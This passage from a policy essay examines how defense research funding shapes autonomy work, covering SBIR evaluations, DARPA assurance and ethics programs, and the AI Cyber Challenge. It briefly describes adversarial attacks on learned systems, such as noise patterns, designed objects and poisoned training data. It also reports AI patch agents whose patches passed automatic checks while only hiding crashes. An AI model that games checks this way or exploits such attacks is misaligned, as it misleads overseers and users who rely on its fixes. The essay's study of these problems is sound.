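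Most economic studies of research funding measure its effect on the amount of research rather than the direction. Their methods still matter here because measuring direction also requires working out what would have happened without the funding.

### Do SBIR awards add research?

Two early studies of SBIR reached opposite conclusions. *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) compared award winners with similar firms over a decade. The winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, but only in regions where venture capitalists were already active. However, officials may have seen promise in the winners that does not appear in the data, so some of them might have outgrown the similar firms without an award.

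Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, tried to remove that bias with an instrumental variable, something that affects a firm's chance of winning but is unrelated to its quality. His instrument was the size of the SBIR budgets at the agencies where each firm could apply. Agencies must spend those budgets, so firms with access to larger ones should win more awards even if they are no better.

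Wallsten found that the awards had no effect on employment and replaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar, an effect called crowding out. In his magazine article *The R&D Boondoggle*, he reports that each award was worth about $500,000 and that each winning firm spent about $530,000 less of its own money on research.

That result rests on only 81 companies. Wallsten had data on 513 firms that applied for Phase II awards between 1990 and 1992, but only publicly traded firms had to disclose their research spending. With so few firms, the drop could be anywhere from under $100,000 to nearly $1 million per award. The instrument may also be imperfect. Firms that could apply to the Defense Department had access to a large SBIR budget, but they also faced defense cuts after the Cold War, which might themselves have reduced the firms' research.

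Publicly traded companies are also unusual among SBIR winners. *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025) found that the median winner was four years old and had five employees. A firm that small may have little research spending of its own to cut.

Sabrina Howell later got much better data, the Energy Department's confidential rankings of SBIR applicants. Her *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared firms just above and just below the funding line, the method she and her colleagues later used on Air Force awards. A Phase I award roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent in a 2014 version of the study. Her 2019 report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. Phase I awards of up to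 $150,000 raised employment by about 19 percent, revenue by about 15 percent, and patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250 percent.

Phase II awards of up to $1 million doubled recipients' citation-weighted patents but had no detectable effect on their employment or revenue. Almost 40 percent of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and firms with venture capital were especially likely not to apply. The rules barred firms that had changed their business strategy or sold more than half of their shares to investors. Phase II may therefore have missed some of the most promising firms that Phase I had helped.

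Howell's results also suggest why Lerner and Wallsten disagreed. Each SBIR award a firm had already won reduced the effect of a new one on its patents by about 20 percent. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell writes that awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. In Wallsten's sample, 61 of the 513 firms had each won more than ten awards in three years. The program may therefore add research at a new five-person company but replace privately funded research at an established contractor.

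### When the funder is also the buyer

The Defense Department may buy the drones it helps firms develop, unlike the Energy Department, which does not buy the solar panels. Howell and colleagues draw on a 2021 paper by Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca, who found that government research contracts lead firms to invest more of their own money. A research contract carries an implicit promise of later orders, possibly without competition, so a firm has a reason to spend more than the contract pays for.

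Expected purchases make it harder to tell whether research funding changed what a firm built. If a firm adds target recognition to its drone after winning a research award, it may be responding to the award or to the larger orders it hopes will follow. It might have started the work before the award because it had seen what the military was buying. An evaluator should therefore record which purchases the defense department had announced or hinted at by the time firms wrote their proposals.

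Defense research money also appears to increase private research across whole industries. *The intellectual spoils of war* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2023) uses data on industries in OECD countries, most of them rich, and on firms in France. Simply comparing industries could mislead because governments may favor those that are already growing. The researchers therefore looked at changes in predicted defense research spending, reasoning that military budgets rise and fall largely for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects.

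"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. The dollar effect depends on how much companies in the industry already spend. If the government spends $1 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $4 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would bring $200 million to $240 million of private money. If companies spend only $500 million, it would bring $25 million to $30 million.

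Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, and the extra research raised productivity. These are strong results about the amount of research, but they do not show which technologies the extra money funded.

### The latest evaluations of defense SBIR

The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) compared 5,919 firms that won defense awards between 2012 and 2020 with more than 34,000 other federal research contractors. The award winners did better on every main outcome. Thirty-four percent had a patent, compared with 7 percent of the others, and 18 percent had raised outside financing, compared with 6 percent. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and location, the National Academies estimated the gaps at about 23 percentage points for patents and 9 for outside financing. The winners were also about 20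 percentage points more likely to get Defense Department contracts outside the program.

The committee says these are correlations. The comparison firms were not rejected applicants, so the gaps reflect the department's skill at choosing firms and the firms' own interest in defense work as well as the effect of the money. The size of the gaps is therefore weaker evidence of additionality than Howell's smaller comparison of firms that narrowly won awards with firms that narrowly lost.

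The same problem affects a finding about frequent winners. Firms with at least five Phase I awards were much more likely than others to get further defense money, which the committee presents as evidence against the criticism of "SBIR mills". Winning five awards may teach a firm how to work with the military, or the department may give that many awards to firms it already intends to keep using. Lerner found that multiple awards did not improve performance. A study by Link and Swann, which Myers and colleagues describe, may explain part of the disagreement. Firms with more past awards had less commercial success when the researchers counted every award, but more when they counted only awards for related technology.

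The committee also calculated that winners received $59.2 billion in other defense contracts over the period, more than four dollars for every dollar of SBIR money. It warns that this is not a return on investment, because the $59.2 billion is also government spending. Myers and colleagues, who did part of their work for the same review, calculated a ratio of 2.7 to 1 for SBIR across the whole government from 2000 to 2021. To interpret that as a return, they had to assume that no winner would have won any federal contract without SBIR and that the government would not have given the work to anyone else. They call these assumptions large, and the Air Force study contradicts the first, because some firms that narrowly missed an award still won defense contracts.

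A rise in a firm's patents after an award does not by itself show that the funded research produced them, and the patents may have little to do with that research. Firms that won Phase II awards later obtained 17,001 patents, but only 271 of them (1.6 percent) acknowledge SBIR or STTR money. Some firms probably don't declare the support, though the law requires it, and an award can also help a firm invent something outside the funded project.

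The committee recommends making the programs permanent, citing their "demonstrated impacts" on the development and fielding of new defense systems. Its data support the claim about development better than the claim about fielding. Of the firms that received further money from the Defense Department, 85 percent got it for research rather than for products the department was buying. The committee suspects that many products reach the military through larger contractors, where they rarely appear in public data.

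### What the usual outcomes leave out

Evaluators count patents, investment and contracts because databases record them. These counts don't measure how the resulting systems behave, so a company could raise all three with a drone that ignores an order to return.

| Outcome | What an increase suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | The firm has invented something new | Whether the invention guides an ambulance or a missile |
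| Private investment | Investors expect the firm to make money | Whether they are paying for the product the agency funded |
| Defense contracts | A military buyer wants the firm's work | Whether the product is safe, and how units use it |
| Sales and jobs | The firm is growing | Which of its products is responsible |

The outcome an evaluation measures can influence what agencies fund. Wallsten describes a 1992 GAO report noting that the Defense Department's SBIR projects led to commercial sales less often than other agencies' projects did. GAO acknowledged that the department tried harder to use the program for its own mission, but asked whether it should emphasize private sales more. A manager who wanted a better report next time could have funded safer commercial projects.

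A study by Babina, Howell and others shows how patent counts can mislead about the direction of research. It linked grant records from 22 universities to researchers' later careers. When federal funding fell, a researcher's chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled, while the chance of founding a high-tech company nearly halved. Researchers also published less, especially basic research. Companies had replaced some of the federal money, and they had more reason than the government to keep control of the results. An evaluator who counted only patents would have concluded that the cuts made these researchers more inventive.

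There is a little evidence about the direction of innovation in defense SBIR itself. Myers and colleagues traced patent citations and found that small firms with SBIR awards were much more likely than other small firms to build on inventions by the largest defense contractors. This fits a program that has mostly solicited improvements to existing aircraft, ships and weapons. It does not show that the awards caused the pattern, because firms already making parts for those systems are the most likely to apply.

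Redirecting scientists also appears to be expensive. The National Institutes of Health funds projects that scientists devise and research on topics that officials name. In a separate 2020 study, Kyle Myers used the named topics to estimate how much money it takes to draw a scientist to slightly different work, and found that it takes a lot. A modest defense call may therefore attract mainly people who already work on its subject. Their research would match the call closely, so an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the funding had changed what they worked on.

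### An evaluation that would measure direction

Myers and colleagues argue that future evaluations should ask how SBIR influences what firms invent, as well as which firms invent. Widder and colleagues' study of defense calls shows what officials asked for, but an evaluator would have to follow the teams to find out what the money changed. An agency could do this for its autonomy awards in five steps.

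1. **Define the capabilities.** Before the competition opens, the agency writes down the categories it will track. For small drones, these might be navigation, target recognition and operator control, meaning a person's ability to stop, recall or redirect the machine. It records separately whether each proposed system carries a weapon.
2. **Classify every proposal before the awards.** Two people who have not seen the scores assign each proposal to a category and settle their disagreements. Software can do the first sort, as it did when Howell and colleagues measured how much Air Force proposals varied, but people should check a sample.
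3. **Keep the rankings.** The evaluator needs the scores and contact details of rejected teams as well as funded ones. The officials who rank proposals should not know where the funding line will fall, which was the practice at the Energy Department.
4. **Follow both groups.** For several years, the evaluator records what each team built, using demonstrations, test reports, software versions and contracts. People who do not know which teams won should classify the results, using the original categories.
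5. **Compare what the two groups built.** The evaluator calculates how many working systems the funding added, and how the mix of capabilities differs between the groups.

An agency could improve on the third step by choosing at random among proposals with nearly equal scores. Wallsten supports a more ambitious version, proposed by the economist Adam Jaffe, in which an agency would randomly reject a few proposals it liked and fund a few it did not. Agencies dislike this idea, but Wallsten points out that the government already requires drug companies to give some patients a placebo.

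Suppose a hypothetical agency pools many competitions and finds 100 teams just above the funding cutoff and 100 just below it. In each group, 40 teams proposed navigation, 30 target recognition and 30 operator control. Five years later, the evaluator classifies each team by the main capability of its working system, if it has one.

| Main capability after five years | 100 funded teams | 100 rejected teams | Difference |
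|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Target recognition | 36 | 12 | +24 |
| Operator control | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| No working system | 28 | 60 | −32 |

The funded teams built 72 working systems and the rejected teams built 40, so the awards added about 32. Judged only by that number, the program would count as a success. But the awards also shifted the work towards finding targets. Target recognition makes up half of the funded systems, compared with 30 percent of the others, while operator control makes up about 8 percent, compared with 20 percent.

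Classifying the proposals helps show when the shift happened. The funded and rejected groups each began with 30 teams that wanted to work on operator control. Suppose that 4 of the funded teams built it and 14 switched to target recognition, while 7 of the rejected teams built it and 2 switched. The selection of proposals could not have caused this difference, because the groups started out alike. The evaluator should look at what happened after the awards, such as a milestone that rewarded hits or a buyer who asked for them.

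Comparing winning and losing applicants cannot measure the influence of the call itself, because both groups read it. A team that dropped an idea to fit the call may have kept to the new plan after losing. To measure this influence, the agency could issue a call on a new topic first in a randomly chosen half of a set of related research fields, then see whether work in those fields changes before the others receive it. Howell has studied other policies by comparing places that adopted them at different times.

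None of this would show whether the systems are safe or how units use them. A drone classified as under operator control might respond badly to a stop order, and a navigation system might end up in a weapon. To find out, an evaluator would have to add test results and records of use to the fourth step.

### Obstacles

Secrecy would distort the results as well as limit them. The National Academies' committee had only public records, which exclude classified contracts and patents. If target recognition work is more likely to be classified than navigation work, a study using public data would undercount target recognition and make the funding look more civilian than it was. A team with security clearances could sort the records into categories inside the department and publish only the totals for each category.

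Information about rejected firms is also hard to get. Howell could study energy applicants only because the Energy Department took her on as an unpaid employee, and even then she could not name the rejected firms. Recent reforms focus on winners. The National Academies recommend a public portal that would link a firm's Phase I, II and III awards, and the April 2026 law that renewed SBIR includes new provisions on awardee data, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*. Better records of winners would help with the fourth step of the design, but the comparison also needs the same information about rejected firms.

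Many programs are too small for this method. In the invented example, chance could plausibly change the 24-team gap in target recognition by about 11 teams in either direction, so that gap is probably real, but the two-team gap in operator control could easily be chance. With 20 teams in each group instead of 100, the margin on the target recognition gap would be about 25 percentage points, and the same 24-point gap would be weak evidence. The energy competitions that Howell studied averaged 11 applicants and 1.7 awards, so an agency would need about 59 competitions of that size to fund 100 teams. A DARPA program with five teams is too small for such a comparison, but its evaluator could still classify the proposals, document what each team changed and when, and interview the teams that lost.

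Results also take years to appear. The National Academies cite an estimate that it takes about five years and $20 million to develop a component from a laboratory demonstration to a prototype tested in realistic conditions. An SBIR award pays far less than $20 million, and the manager who started the program has usually left before the five years are up. The evaluator can classify each team's work after one, three and five years to detect a shift early, but early results are less reliable because a team may demonstrate one capability and sell another.

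Finally, rejected teams may get money elsewhere. Suppose that 25 of the 100 rejected teams in the example won a similar award from another agency. The 24-team gap would then measure what this agency's awards added when other funders were available. If the other awards had the same effect as this agency's, the effect of an award compared with no award at all would be larger:

24 / (1 − 0.25) = 32 teams per 100

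A manager deciding whether to keep the program needs the smaller figure, while Congress needs the larger one to decide how much to spend on such awards overall. Leaving out the 25 teams that found other money would make the agency's awards seem more effective than they were, because those teams are probably among the best of the rejected teams and the remaining 75 would be a weaker comparison group.

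## Funding research on reliability and safety

The awards in the invented example drew teams away from operator control. A funder that wants the opposite can pay for safety properties directly, as DARPA has done for more than a decade. One of its early programs produced the helicopter software that hired attackers failed to break out of. In a conference talk, Fisher (2025) described later DARPA programs on subjects such as reading data safely and gathering evidence that software is sound. Those methods work best on code that people wrote line by line, but autonomous machines increasingly run on software that learned from examples, so testers have no written rules to check it against.

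### Explanations and guarantees

A neural network that labels a truck as a tank gives its operator no reason for the label. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, DARPA planned its Explainable AI program in 2015 to address this problem, and research ran from 2017 to 2021. The planners assumed that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were also the hardest to explain. They paid some teams to build models that people could interpret and interfaces that presented the explanations. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the work also needed psychology, because an explanation has to lead a user to trust the system the right amount.

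DARPA spent $17.4 million on the program in fiscal year 2018 and requested $26.1 million for 2020, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). It planned to score both the systems and their explanations on government-chosen test problems in data analysis and autonomy. An explanation would score well if it helped the user. It can do so even when the system is wrong, since the user may then catch the mistake. The final product was to be a library of software modules that defense and commercial developers could refine for their own use. The library would start in a weak position if GAO was right that DARPA's results reach users mainly when someone already wants them.

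Through Assured Autonomy, which ran alongside it, DARPA sought "continual assurance", meaning evidence of safety that researchers establish during design and the machine keeps checking as it runs. Existing safety standards mostly assume that a person is in control and that a system stops learning once it is in use. The program's budget was similar, at $15.7 million in 2018 and a requested $25.6 million for 2020.

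DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the tests that ended the first phase, after 18 months of work:

- **Aircraft.** Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and two companies worked with Boeing on a small aircraft taxiing along an airfield. Their software noticed an obstacle and steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its feed, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.
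- **Ground vehicle.** HRL Laboratories used mathematical analysis to find situations in which a neural network would behave dangerously, then confirmed them in simulation. On a real military buggy, its software sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles, and computer-checked proofs covered part of that software.
- **Undersea drone.** Teams from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a drone that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. It finished in much less time, and with much simpler instructions, than such a mission usually needs.

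These were demonstrations in a few settings, and the program's manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work remained before anyone could use the technology in practice. The undersea test also shows how hard it is to separate assurance from new abilities, because its most striking result was that the drone needed less direction from people.

DARPA planned to make the program's tools public for both commercial and defense use. In 2022 it took a different approach with a new program called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. In its call for proposals, DARPA sought systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning, in which software follows explicit rules, and excluded modest improvements to existing methods. Combining the two is attractive because testers can inspect the rules even if the learned part stays opaque.

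### Deception and attack

Learned software also fails when someone sets out to fool it. An attacker can add a faint pattern of noise to an image, or put a specially designed object in front of the camera, and the software may misidentify the scene. DARPA's program on this problem was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Bruce Draper, who had earlier worked on Mind's Eye as a university researcher, was managing the program by 2021.

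GARD's researchers built a public test platform called Armory, where anyone can run a defense against known attacks, change the scenario and see whether the defense still works. Letting users change the scenario addresses a weakness of DARPA's driving and dogfighting contests, where teams could prepare for one course or one kind of opponent. Publishing the platform also makes it harder to claim success for a defense that works only against the attack its inventor chose.

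GARD had a recipient waiting for its results, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA had given the office some of the program's tools. This handover counts as a transition under the department's broader definition, but it does not show whether any program office has used the tools to test a weapon. The program had $10 million in fiscal year 2024, and DARPA requested nothing for it after that.

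The next step was to examine systems that the military already uses. In March 2025, DARPA (2025) invited proposals for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program on the security of AI in battlefield systems. According to its notice, researchers have concentrated on keeping AI reliable at the moment it makes a decision. An attacker can compromise these systems through more than the camera, for example through the software's training data or the computer it runs on.

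### Scoring ethics

The ASIMOV program is DARPA's attempt to measure whether an autonomous weapon can follow ethical norms. DARPA published the call, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), in January 2024 and had awarded seven contracts by that December. According to DARPA (2024), the teams are to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. For example, a drone might be ready to attack a lone radar in a desert but not the same radar beside a school.

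The software company Kitware received one contract, worth $3.9 million. Kitware (2024) says its benchmark will compare a system's behavior with military ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent. These standards can conflict, since a system that faithfully carries out an unlawful order follows the commander's intent but breaks the laws of war. The benchmark will be useful only if a good result on intent cannot make up for a poor one on the laws of war.

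Keller explains in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that ASIMOV is modeled on the technology readiness level, a scale from early idea to proven product that engineers have used since the 1970s. Readiness levels caught on because they let people who are not engineers compare projects, which may be why officials want a similar score for ethics. But if an ethics score caught on in the same way, contractors could tune their weapons to the benchmark's scenarios to reach a target number.

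ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems* identifies people who test weapons for the military as the intended users. The program's two phases last 24 months in total, so work that began with the December 2024 awards would finish around the end of 2026.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

For software security, DARPA instead held a prize contest for systems that find and repair flaws in the open-source programs that hospitals, utilities and banks rely on. The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 with the health agency ARPA-H, and DARPA's *AIxCC* puts the prizes at $29.5 million, including $7 million for small businesses. To take a prize and compete in the final, entrants had to agree to release their systems to the public.

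An earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, had programs attack one another's software as well as defend their own. The newer rules paid for repair. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code of all seven finalists and the organizers' records, and they set out the scoring:

| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
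| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A judgment on whether someone else's bug report is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| A correct link between these findings for one flaw | Up to 7, with a penalty of up to 7 for a wrong link |

A system earned the most points for submitting immediately and half as many for submitting at the last minute. Inaccurate submissions reduced the score only modestly. A system that was right half the time lost 6 percent, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent.

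Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024. Their systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Seven teams went on to the final a year later. Each got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models, and its system then had to run without human help for about 143 hours. The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that language models could not reproduce them from training data.

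DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the figure. The average patch took 45 minutes. Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung Research, won $4 million. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

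DARPA's best-known figure from the AIxCC contest is a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" is any successful proof, patch, judgment or link, so one flaw can count several times for each team. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. This overstates what one user would pay, since seven systems were often working on the same flaw, but it is a better guide than $152 to what the contest achieved for the money spent. Neither number includes the prizes or the engineers' time.

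Zhang and colleagues also checked how hard the problems were. Fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Two simple AI agents, given a working proof of each flaw, together patched 36. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, mostly because their language models could read the code. But several systems broke down, including those in second and third place, which stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

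The more worrying result is that human reviewers rejected many of the simple agents' patches that had passed every automatic check, 38 percent for one agent and 46 percent for the other. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without fixing the underlying fault, and others changed what the program did. Among the finalists, about 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, against 32 percent of Theori's. The accuracy penalty dropped Theori from second place to third, but it still won $1.5 million with about two-thirds of its patches wrong. That penalty looks too mild for software in a hospital pump.

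### What became of the tools

After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists that used their systems on real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Theori sells a commercial version of its system. Trail of Bits, which came second, still works mainly on open-source software. It also has a medical device project with the Department of Health and Human Services, for which it had to build a new system. Few contests of this kind have produced something useful so quickly, and the release rule and the additional prize money probably both helped.

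Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. By the spring, Theori had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not understand how the tools would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Attackers can use the same tools without permission. The scoring favored repair, but a system has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so anyone can use a released system to find flaws. Whether the tools help defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders install the patches.

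It is also unclear how much of this would have happened without DARPA. The contest relied on commercial language models, whose makers donated the credits. By spring 2026, Anthropic had withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding serious flaws. The finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their systems do similar work for much less money. DARPA's clearest contribution is therefore probably cheap, public tools with a way to check patches, since automated bug-hunting was coming anyway.

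### The share that goes to assurance

Funding for assurance and funding for autonomy are both spread across many budget lines, so they can be compared only in part. The best figures, from DARPA's 2019 budget book, cover one applied research project on AI that included the Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programs.

| Fiscal year | The two safety programs | Whole AI project | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
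| 2018 | $33.1 million | $69.2 million | 48% |
| 2019 | $36.4 million | $96.9 million | 38% |
| 2020 (request) | $51.6 million | $161.2 million | 32% |

DARPA's funding for safety research grew by more than half in two years, but its share of the agency's AI funding fell because DARPA was starting new AI programs faster. A third is still a large share, but it should not be applied to the Defense Department as a whole. It describes research at an agency that favors hard scientific problems, before the military was buying autonomous drones in large numbers.

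The Department of War requested $112.4 million for fiscal year 2027 for the office that independently tests weapons in realistic conditions, down from the $336.1 million the office received for 2026. Over the same period, the department's whole research and testing account would rise from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion, so the office's share would fall from about 0.16 percent to about 0.03 percent. The office tests every kind of weapon, and its entire budget would equal about 0.2 percent of the $53.6 billion that the department wants for autonomy. The services also pay for testing inside their own programs, so these figures understate total spending on testing. They are a fairly good measure of how much the department wants to spend on testers who do not answer to the program they are testing.

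ASIMOV is small compared with Drone Dominance, which costs $1.1 billion. If ASIMOV's other six contracts are about the size of Kitware's, the program costs under $30 million.

### Safer weapons, or more of them

Assurance research may make autonomous systems safer. It may also lead militaries to field weapons that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory, because officials will not approve a weapon that nobody can vouch for.

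DARPA's documents support the second possibility, at least as a description of what the agency wanted. In its 2019 budget book, DARPA justified Explainable AI partly on the ground that leaders must "feel confident enough to deploy and use AI-enabled systems". It said Assured Autonomy would let the department deploy learning systems "more rapidly and efficiently". It also requested $24.1 million for a third program, Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, to cut the time and cost of approval and certification. DARPA blamed the delays on "excessive human involvement", and one planned use of the program was to automate the accreditation of military software.

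Even if funders support assurance research to speed up the use of autonomous weapons, that does not show that weak assurance was delaying them. Software flew the X-62A in dogfights before formal verification methods for that software existed. The department ordered tens of thousands of drones after contests too short to reveal much about rare mistakes. Because the military went ahead without strong assurance in cases like these, more assurance could hardly have sped up the weapons, though it might have made them more reliable.

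The argument is stronger for weapons that need senior approval, because reviewers ask for evidence that the weapon works as intended, and assurance researchers supply it. A stricter approval process therefore makes a good assurance method more valuable to whoever wants a weapon approved, which is awkward for people who want strict rules. Nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether such evidence has ever changed a decision, since officials do not say which weapons they have reviewed.

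The best answer depends on which of the three meanings of "safer" is used. If it means more reliable, the first answer is fairly clearly the best. An aircraft that stops when its camera fails is better than one that carries on, and a target recognizer that a painted pattern cannot fool is better than one that it can.

Whether assurance research reduces harm to people depends on how much more a force uses the weapon. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target in 4 of every 100 attacks, and assurance work brings that down to 1. The force would then make as many mistakes in 4,000 attacks with the new drone as it did in 1,000 with the old one, and approval for missions that were previously too risky could well take it past 4,000. This calculation also leaves out people who die in attacks that go as planned. If the force would otherwise have used artillery, the comparison should start from the artillery's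 mistakes. The Cyber Challenge mostly avoids this problem because its product is repaired civilian software.

Controllability has benefited least from this funding. None of the three Assured Autonomy demonstrations that DARPA described involved a person ordering the machine to stop. The aircraft stopped itself, which is valuable but doesn't show whether it would obey a commander's order. ASIMOV could do more, since the military's ethical principles for AI include being "governable", which covers people's ability to shut a system down. A poor score would then give testers a reason to reject a weapon, if there are still enough testers to run the test.

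## Steering autonomy towards safer uses through funding

Developers can sell better navigation to civilian and military buyers, and better target recognition helps them win contests. Few customers ask for a drone that stops when ordered to, so a funder who wants one has to pay for that ability specifically.

### Speeding up the protective technologies

Differential technology development means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they protect against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed the idea in 2002, thought that bans on commercially attractive technologies would never be fully effective, but that people could still affect how fast each technology develops. His definition, quoted in Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), combines slowing dangerous technologies with speeding up beneficial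 ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates why order matters. Nothing about vaccines required them to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first they could have prevented the epidemics that ships carried to the Americas. He divides protective technologies into three kinds, each of which has a counterpart in drones:

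- **Safety technologies** change the dangerous thing itself. Since the 1960s, for example, coded locks have made nuclear weapons harder to misuse. A drone's counterpart is a stop command that works under jamming.
- **Defensive technologies** protect people without changing the dangerous thing. A system that shoots down drones over a hospital is one.
- **Substitute technologies** reach the same goal with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. A drone that jams a radar could replace one that blows it up.

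Critics mainly object that nobody can reliably tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen's best example is the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed. It looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be readier to strike first. An essay on the blog The Course Correct imagines a country that walls itself off from its neighbors. One neighbor has deadly germs that it never dared to use, because the disease would spread back across the border. The wall removes that fear and makes a germ attack more likely.

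The problem is worse for AI, which *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as generally neutral between attack and defense. Sandberg concedes that his approach works least well for general-purpose technologies. He also describes how the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber.

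These criticisms apply most strongly to defensive systems. A counter-drone system can protect a hospital or an advancing army, whereas a stop command does the same job whoever owns the drone. A stop command also meets Sandberg's conditions for a technical fix that is likely to work, because it acts directly on the problem, anyone can time it with a stopwatch, and engineers can add it to existing machines. Funders therefore have a stronger case for choosing particular features than for sorting whole technologies into safe and dangerous. Sandberg and his co-authors are similarly modest in an earlier paper of the same name, which presents the approach as one lens among several and no substitute for wider governance (Sandberg, 2022).

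### What to ask for, test and exclude

A funder has six main tools, which act at different points in the pipeline.

| Tool | When it acts | A sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a safety ability in the call | Before teams choose a project | Teams resubmit old proposals with a new opening page |
| A safety condition in the test | While teams build | Drones pass, then units switch the feature off |
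| Excluding some projects | When teams apply | Proposals cluster just outside the forbidden wording |
| Promising to buy a safety feature | Before firms invest | Only firms with a finished product enter |
| Money for independent testing | Before purchase | No program has ever changed a design after a bad result |
| Publication rules | After the research | Successes appear in print and failures do not |

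The easiest way for a funder to steer autonomy towards safer uses is to ask for them. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* points out that a buyer can influence a weapon's design, while a lawyer reviewing the weapon can only judge whether forces may use it. A research funder can influence the design even earlier. In 2026, for example, DARPA received proposals for rescue robots because it requested only those.

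A funding call on a new subject tends to attract people who already work on it, and a team can deliver an excellent stop command that no drone maker installs. A fully open topic brings in more firms, but the funder can no longer ask for a particular safety feature. With a tailored open topic, the funder can specify the ability and let applicants choose the machine. For example, it could request any method that lets one operator recall ten drones within five seconds while an enemy jams the radio.

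A safety condition built into the test affects even teams that have no interest in safety. It works best as an entry requirement, like the emergency stop in DARPA's Urban Challenge. It also has to cover drones that have lost their link to the operator. A pass-or-fail trial could check whether a drone stays within the time and area its commander intended, as Directive 3000.09 requires. Companies and soldiers will resist this more than a simple stop button, because it prevents some attacks that would have succeeded.

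The nuclear locks show how such a condition can fail after everyone has met it. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks and was slow to install them, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. A funder should therefore inspect the drones that military units are using, as well as those at the contest. According to FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Defense Department also lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, so there is little to stop a manager from lowering the threshold when a favorite team fails.

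A funder can exclude weapons work at no cost, and researchers who object to weapons then know they can safely apply. Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that bans tend to hold when the technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, and when a single body decides. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has held fairly well, partly because interest in such weapons is low. Target-recognition software meets none of these conditions, since it is small, popular and easy to write in private.

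A funder should therefore exclude specific weapons with an obvious use, as the European Defence Fund does, rather than whole fields of software. An applicant can still reword a project's description until the project falls outside the rule. Nielsen nevertheless thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, and points out that a lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar.

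### Paying for a safety feature in advance

Once a company has invested in a product, the buyer knows the company cannot recover that money and can push the price down. Companies foresee this and invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem. A purchase commitment solves it by fixing the price before the company invests.

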